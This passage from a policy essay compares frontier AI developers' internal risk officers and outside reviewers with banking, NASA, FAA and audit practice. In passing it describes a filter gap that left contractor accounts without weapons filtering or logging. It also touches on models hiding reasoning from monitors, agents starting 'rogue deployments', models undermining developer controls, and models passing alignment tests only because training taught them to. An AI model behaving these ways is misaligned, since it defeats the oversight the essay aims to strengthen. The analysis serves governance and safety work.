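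| | Who writes the case | Who judges it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New North Sea platform, 1993 rules | Operator | HSE | HSE |
| Nimrod | Manufacturer and ministry team | The same ministry team, with an adviser | The ministry |
| OpenAI | Staff | An internal advisory group, then leadership | Leadership, overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic | Staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; sometimes the board and trust |
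| Google DeepMind | Staff | An internal governance body | The same body |

OpenAI's row follows its 2025 framework, which it has been rewriting since August. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it, and the executives need their approval only when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk. Most other frameworks are less clear, and Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who made the final decision or could veto it.

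All three AI companies therefore look more like the Ministry of Defence than an offshore operator. Their staff may be more careful than the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case, and they at least know that their models are dangerous. But the executives who judge the safety case are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, whereas an offshore operator had to convince a regulator that lost nothing if the platform stayed shut.

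Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must make safety cases and whether those cases are good enough. Britain gave its offshore regulator that power after the Piper Alpha disaster but has not given it to the AI Security Institute. The institute says it wants to help develop best practice and is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

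## Independent challenge inside the company

A company whose executives judge their own safety case can still employ people to argue against them. Banks do this through three lines of defence, which divide risk work among staff who take risks, staff who oversee and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both groups. A trader who buys a bond is in the first line and is responsible for its risk. A risk manager in the second line measures the position separately and can object to it. An auditor in the third line might later pick 50 breaches of risk limits from the past year and check how the trader and the risk manager responded to each. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) bars internal auditors from helping to design or run the controls they audit.

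An organisation chart can show three lines of defence when only one of them has any influence. To judge whether a challenger is independent, it helps to ask who they report to, who sets their pay, what information they can see and what they can stop. A risk manager who reports to the head of trading and shares in the desk's bonus is not independent, even if the chart places them in the second line.

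### The chief risk officer

Large banks put the second line under a chief risk officer. The Basel Committee wants this person to report directly to the board or its risk committee, and to be able to meet them without executives in the room. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's pay, budget and dismissal. A bank that removes its chief risk officer should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. These requirements make it harder for a chief executive to dismiss an officer for raising objections. The officer should not run a business that earns revenue or, in principle, hold another senior job.

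The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) requires some independent challenge at American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The board's risk committee can have no other function, and its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and, at least quarterly, to the risk committee. The officer's pay must be consistent with "an objective assessment of the risks".

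The Basel Committee points out that a chief risk officer who helps approve a loan may later have to criticise it. Some banks therefore let the officer veto loans but not vote for them, so the business remains responsible for the decision to lend.

### Validating a bank's models

In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a VaR calculation or a credit score. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk of such models being wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve called it SR 11-7. The FDIC, another bank regulator, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

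The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) centres on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should generally not have built it, should not use it and should have no stake in whether it passes. They examine its theory and data, test it with extreme inputs, compare it with other models and check its forecasts against what happened. The bank should review every model at least once a year. If validators find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or restrict its use until the faults are fixed.

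The regulators had good reason not to leave this work to a model's users, who seldom complain about errors that favour them. JPMorgan's traders, for example, had little reason to look for the spreadsheet error that helped to halve their reported VaR in 2012. The FDIC also suggests judging validators' influence by whether the bank has changed models because of their findings.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and still expect the challengers to have expertise, independence and standing. But they no longer ask for a yearly review of every model, and they consider the rigour of a validation more important than the validators' position in the organisation. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act if poor control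 of models leads to unsafe practices.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. For now, banks have more official advice on checking a formula that predicts mortgage defaults than on checking an AI agent that handles mortgage applications. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask for information about how banks use generative AI and AI agents.

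The nearest equivalent to a bank's model at an AI developer is the set of tests and arguments behind a claim that a system is safe. In 2025, an internal Anthropic team reviewed the company's pilot sabotage report, which the team had not written, and Anthropic published the review. This was roughly what banks mean by validation. As employees, the reviewers had some stake in the result, but they had the competence that an outside risk manager would probably have lacked.

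### NASA after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers wanted the military to take pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the request. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and the managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. In August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule required proof that it was safe.

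The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its cost and schedule and could also waive its technical requirements, so the people who gained from a waiver could grant it. The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority that would be responsible for the requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

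NASA has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and crew health. These specialists work alongside a programme, but their funding and chain of command are outside it. A programme manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their formal agreement. If they refuse, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator. If lives are at risk, the people taking the risk must also consent. Unlike astronauts, the people a dangerous AI model might harm can't give that consent.

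In June 2006, under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men kept their objection on the record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew safely that July.

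One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But the objection reached the agency's leaders before the launch, and he took personal responsibility for overruling it. In 2003 the engineers' concerns never reached the agency's leaders.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had all three lines of defence when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos, in 2021. Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang and used contracts with several banks to make very large bets on a few shares. When those shares fell that March, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed.

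The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report that July. It found that the bank's systems had detected the danger. During 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential exposure to Archegos reached more than ten times the $20 million limit, and staff discussed the breaches for months.

The investigators blamed both the first and second lines. The business that served hedge funds had its own risk team, whose head had come from a job looking after clients. In 2019 the business agreed to accept much less collateral from Archegos. The bank's separate credit risk department saw the breaches but never forced the business to act on them. In February 2021 the business finally proposed stricter terms, but Archegos kept postponing the discussion. Between 11 and 19 March the bank still paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its bets. Credit Suisse's eventual loss was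 more than 340 times the roughly $16 million of revenue that Archegos brought in during 2020.

The credit risk department had a separate reporting line and could see the numbers, but it didn't insist that the breaches end, and they went on for so long that they came to seem normal. Having several lines of defence may even have made this easier, because the business could assume that credit risk would object to anything really dangerous, and credit risk could assume that the business knew its client.

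### The 737 MAX

America's aviation regulator, the FAA, doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work when the 737 MAX was new, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

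The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. It played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. According to a September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

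In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these representatives individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Boeing also changed how it managed them, including whom they reported to. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about furloughs and about salaries, which Boeing still controlled.

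### Challengers at the AI developers

Few frontier safety frameworks create a role whose main purpose is to challenge decisions. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, though some may employ auditors whom their frameworks don't mention.

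Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has real power, but the role combines tasks that a bank would divide between at least two lines of defence. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the officer judges the Risk Reports with the chief executive, reviews major contracts and oversees whether the policy has enough resources. The officer is also responsible for carrying out the policy, decides what it means, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. An officer who has approved a release and run its safeguards is badly placed to report later that the safeguards don't work.

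In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. By the FDIC's three conditions, he was strong on competence and influence, since he understood the models and few people at the company could ignore him, but weak on incentives. The Basel Committee's rule against holding two senior jobs would normally have prevented a bank from making the same appointment.

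Anthropic has added some protection against this concentration of duties. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and one of the possible recipients must be an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board receives a quarterly summary of all such reports. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, so many people would have a chance to spot a misleading claim. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy. These could amount to an internal audit, but the policy doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of the officer. The policy also has no rules on the officer's pay or dismissal.

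The Long-Term Benefit Trust is much more independent. Its members hold no equity in the company, and since July they have included Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis (Anthropic, 2026). The trust also controls Anthropic's board, though Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the company's planned stock-market listing to put increasing pressure on this structure. Anthropic briefs the trustees regularly and sends them its Risk Reports along with the internal criticism. They can also ask for an outside review. But trustees who don't work at the company depend heavily on what its staff tell them. Bank directors have the same problem, which is one reason they have auditors who report to them.

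OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the leadership that can reject its advice also appoints its members. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check and can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and not an OpenAI employee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements on OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so the company can't quietly abolish the committee. It is fairly close to a bank's risk committee, but OpenAI's framework lacks a chief risk officer who works inside the company every day and answers to that committee.

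| | Reports to | Pay or funding | Access | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank's chief risk officer | Board or its risk committee | Approved by the board or committee | All necessary information; private meetings with the board | A veto at some banks |
| NASA's technical authorities | Specialist chiefs outside the programme | Outside the programme's budget | Work alongside the programme | Can refuse; the administrator can overrule |
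| FAA representatives at Boeing, before 2019 | Boeing managers | Boeing | What colleagues shared | Could refuse approval, at some risk to their careers |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy | Full Risk Reports and staff criticism | Approves jointly with the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | No rule in the framework | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | None; it makes recommendations |

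Pay is the hardest of these to fix at an AI company. Many employees own shares or options that may lose value if a launch is late, so nearly every internal reviewer stands to lose money by objecting. A company could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, though some would no doubt resent it. It could also publish how often its officer or advisory group had stopped or changed a release, and how often leadership had overruled them, so that outsiders could apply the FDIC's test of influence.

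### The contractor filter gap

For eleven months, a flag turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for its contractors. This case shows what each line of defense should have been doing, and finding the flag did not require an understanding of neural networks.

The first line was the people who ran the filters and the contractor platforms. Any of them would have found the gap by logging in as a contractor and asking a forbidden question. The staff who managed the outside vendors also had reason to be careful. The Next Web reports that most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers, and Anthropic has acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

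A second line could have demanded the full list of account types that a safety case would need. By comparing the number of alerts from each platform, it might also have noticed that these platforms had none when there should have been hundreds. Some people were asking dangerous questions on them on purpose, and Anthropic's later search found 757 high-risk transcripts from its own teams and another 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Working filters should have caught many of these, but none reached a reviewer because the flag had also turned off the logging.

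The officer's duty to review major contracts might also have helped. The policy gives deployment partnerships as an example, but a contract that lets thousands of strangers use an unfiltered model deserves at least as much attention.

An auditor could have helped by choosing some accounts at random and testing them, without relying on the first line's list. If all three lines work from the same list, they will all miss any account type it omits, much as one failed switchboard can disable two pumps. Random checks every three months would have limited the gap to about three months instead of eleven, provided each check included a contractor account.

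*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls Anthropic's correction of its February weapons rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade", but thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to.

A company that discloses a long-standing gap in its controls should also explain who found it and how. If a scheduled check found the gap, the controls worked, though very slowly. If an engineer came across it by chance, the controls didn't work at all, and the next gap could last just as long.

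Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop its staff from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. These controls should prevent some similar mistakes, but someone else still has to check that they are switched on.

### How much structure a fast company needs

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that AI companies adopt the three-lines model used by banks. Research and product teams would form the first line, specialists in risk and compliance the second, and internal auditors the third. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argued that the auditors should report to the board and be independent of senior management. Such auditors could identify safeguards that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture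 of the risk, and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

Schuett concedes that audits slow a company down, that executives can win the auditors over, and that auditors are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious for the most difficult questions, because few people can judge whether a test for hidden abilities is sound, and many of them already work on the research teams that an auditor would have to check. But many important failures are simpler, such as the filter gap, which an auditor with a contractor's login could have found.

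A common objection to independent challenge is that small, fast companies need lighter structures, and banking regulators partly accept this. The Basel Committee allows smaller banks to combine roles when they can't avoid it, provided that the roles are compatible. Bank Director's *When do you need a chief risk officer* reports that banks usually start to consider a dedicated officer as they approach $1 billion in assets. A start-up with 20 employees has no good reason to copy JPMorgan's structure. Speed also matters, because a year-long audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

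However, the Basel Committee also wants a bank's controls to match its complexity and risk, and a small AI company could create a very large risk. The leading developers are no longer small anyway. If Anthropic lists its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, it will have to set up an internal audit function within a year, because the exchange, unlike Nasdaq, requires one of every listed company. The board could then decide whether the auditors examine only the accounts or the filters as well.

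Credit Suisse had a far heavier review structure than any AI developer, and it still lost $5.5 billion. This supports the American regulators' new emphasis on how rigorous a review is over where it sits in the organisation. But a rigorous reviewer still needs protection from the people under review. At an AI company, a lighter structure might consist of one senior person and a few engineers who are paid in cash rather than shares and report to a committee of the board. They could log in to any system without warning and hold up a release for a few days while the committee decides. A company that spends billions of dollars on training could easily afford this, and it would rarely delay anything by more than a week.

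## Review by outsiders

Even a well-protected internal reviewer draws a salary from the company, so companies also ask outsiders to check their work. These outsiders do three jobs, though people call most of it "auditing". An auditor checks whether a company follows a standard. A peer reviewer runs a similar operation elsewhere and looks for weaknesses that an experienced operator would notice. An expert judges whether a claim about risk is true, such as whether a bond is as safe as its seller says.

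The difference matters because a company can pass an audit and still be dangerous if the standard leaves out the danger. Each job has a long history in another industry and a well-known weakness.

### Auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing both fees. Until then, accountants had largely supervised themselves.

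In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It writes auditing standards, inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and can fine or ban them. The same law stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made directors from outside management responsible for hiring the auditor.

Companies pay their own auditors, and the audits are often poor. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the average audit is probably better.

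Even a competent audit has a narrow scope. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts 14 days before the bank failed in March 2023. The accounts disclosed how far the bank's bonds had fallen in value, as the rules required, but KPMG didn't have to assess whether depositors were about to withdraw their money en masse.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some team members work at other plants, so they know what a well-run control room looks like and which shortcuts tired crews are likely to take. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grade with the other operators' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

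Peer review among nuclear operators works partly because an accident at one plant hurts all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did. American utilities were also mostly regional monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they lost little by helping one another.

INPO's weakness is its secrecy: outsiders can't judge how strict it is because it keeps its plant reports and grades from the public to encourage staff to speak openly. INPO also reviewed Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through its reactor lid, and the corrosion continued.

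AI has nothing like INPO, the industry body through which US nuclear operators review each other's plants. The nearest attempt came in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, but they didn't inspect each other's monitoring or security. A visiting team from a rival AI company could learn secrets worth billions of dollars, which was never much of a problem for utilities in different states. AI companies do share the nuclear operators' interest in preventing an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry.

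### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

The agencies also relied on bad models and on data from a long rise in house prices, so the fees don't explain everything. But a bank that disliked one agency's preliminary opinion could go to another. Suppose each of three agencies wrongly gives a bad security its top rating 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A bank that can publish whichever opinion it likes best will get an undeserved top rating for about 27% of its bad securities (1 − 0.9³), even if every agency is honest.

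Most outside reviews of AI companies are expert judgements of risk claims, so they resemble credit ratings more than financial audits. The AI company usually chooses the reviewer and decides what the reviewer can see.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done most of the published reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's first attempt at a written risk argument. METR saw an unredacted copy of the report, an internal team's criticism of it and samples of test data. It also questioned staff and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about it.

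METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might behave badly "instinctually", without any written reasoning for a monitor to catch, but thought this unlikely.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, after Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. This is a good use of a reviewer, but readers see a tidier argument than the one the company first produced.

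In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It was much more critical in May, when it examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are known to answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", whereas a bank that backtests its trading model must count missing data against itself. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

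METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, showed that the model couldn't automate research. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion without showing that it was right, and a reviewer who gave only a pass or a fail couldn't have reported both facts. A company that reasons badly may be wrong about its next model even if it was right about this one.

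### Employee-like access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it "employee-like" and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

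METR published two papers on Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

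Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up, which is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be useful to anyone trying to copy it. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

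Investors don't see an auditor's working papers either, but the PCAOB can inspect them and penalise an auditor whose evidence doesn't support its opinion. Nobody has that power over METR, so readers have to trust its judgement on evidence that METR says experts could interpret differently.

The August report was also nearly 12 weeks old by then. Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR had evaluated by 1 September. METR's separate assessment of research in October made up for part of the delay.

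### Four companies in one report

METR has also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. Each also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

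METR organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to start one that would be very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The report did not need the companies' approval, but each company could redact its own private information. Until a company approved the use of that information, it could also withdraw without METR announcing it. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked how the review was going and left without readers ever knowing. The same problem arises when a bank publishes only the credit rating it likes best.

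METR needs good relationships with the companies, and it wrote that this had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also said it had left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. A rating agency that lost one bank's business could rate another bank's bonds, but METR has only four frontier developers to study and would lose a quarter of its subjects if one stopped cooperating. METR's criticism in May shows that such a reviewer can still publish an unwelcome finding, though readers can't tell how many findings a reviewer chooses to leave out.

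### Assessors inside OpenAI

Testing a model just before release misses anything that happens earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who sees only the model can't tell whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

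In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with four organisations. The pilot's rules cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how long OpenAI has to respond before publication.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

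In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke that behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

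The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a nonprofit research lab that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in more detail than any of the others. OpenAI pays for computing and provides desks and devices, but Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

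In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

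Casual conversations matter because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for. An assessor who requested records on every safeguard for Anthropic's public products would not have found the flag that disabled filters for its contractors, but someone complaining about the contractors' platform over lunch might have mentioned it.

### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only for reports on models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Even then, a review is required only if the public version of the report is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

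The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic can leave out only what it must withhold for legal reasons. The reviewing organisation and the people involved can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, although that review can stay private.

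Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which has become a practical problem. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, said it "may imminently meet" the part of the threshold about faster progress. After reading METR's public assessment, she concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

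METR carried out its review anyway, so the public lost nothing this time. But a reviewer who believes that a model has crossed the threshold can't make the next review compulsory. That happens only if Anthropic reaches the same conclusion or the trust requests a review. A simpler rule would require a review of every heavily redacted report, whatever the model's abilities.

Anthropic also promises to commission a review closer to an audit, in which a third party will check about once a year whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review would reveal whether a report was late, but it would not cover whether the report was correct.

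### Can a company still interfere?

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that none of the companies promised not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. The table shows what companies could do to the published text under several arrangements in 2026.

| Review | Access | Company's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies, May | Internal models and private information | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Some supporting details removed |
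| METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Model with and without some safeguards; written answers | Approve or block | Published |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten working days with the model; scores on 212 benchmarks; an interview | Review and edit | METR signed off on the final text |
| METR, misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes of wording |
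| METR, automated research, November | Extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information | Most of the best evidence removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Not yet published |

METR (2026) disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had the right to edit the Mythos 5.1 summary and that the work was unpaid. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but that they changed none of their conclusions during the review process before publication. They had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangement.

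Anthropic has now come close to making the missing promise. Its policy, in force since July, is not to restrict what its external reviewers publish, including complaints about its own conduct, except to protect confidential information. Under the October terms, it gave up any veto over METR. Сизов reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and that METR can state publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Anthropic could still redact anything non-public from the November assessment, which METR had started months earlier. The next assessment should show how much difference the narrower terms make.

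OpenAI has not gone as far. Apollo says that the company can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which only embedded assessors can reach, so the public won't learn what it finds in them.

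Financial auditors have a stronger remedy than AI assessors when a company withholds important evidence. They must qualify their opinion or refuse to give one, and the Securities and Exchange Commission won't accept a listed company's accounts in either case. An AI assessor can report that redactions weakened its conclusions, but the company can still release its model.

### A standard to audit against

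Outside review also requires a standard for how much access and evidence reviewers need before they call a claim verified. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed one when it launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says the framework defines four AI Assurance Levels. They range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A company that advertised an audit would have to state its level, so customers could tell a two-week test from a year of inspection.

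Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the framework. They know outside evaluation well, but they have an interest in rules that call for more of it. A separate group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Transluce will use it to report the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own list for assessors in September, with four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Allowing time to fix a security hole before it is disclosed is standard practice in software, and reasonable. But a listed company doesn't write the rules for its own audit, and the PCAOB exists partly because accountants once wrote audit rules with little supervision.

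The rules on independence also need to be stricter. Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Andersen's consulting fees gave it a reason to keep Enron happy even though it could have survived losing Enron as a client, just as Accenture could survive losing its business with Anthropic. A standard modelled on the law passed after Enron's collapse would make an evaluator choose between judging a developer and selling that developer's products.

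A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit the most important claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. If an auditor certified a company on that basis, the public would be relying on private judgement presented as measurement. She would rather see the evidence published so that many researchers could argue over it and develop standards from there.

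Cotra is right about claims like "this model has no dangerous goals". An auditor can't check them against a standard, so the most anyone can offer is an expert's opinion and the reasons for it. But developers also make ordinary claims, for example that a shutdown system works within 35 seconds, and a competent auditor could test these now.

Financial auditors started work before their standards were perfect. In 1938 investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had recorded about $10 million of nonexistent inventory in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. The profession then began requiring auditors to watch companies count their inventory and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. AI auditors could start with equally simple checks.

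## Supervision, incident reporting and penalties

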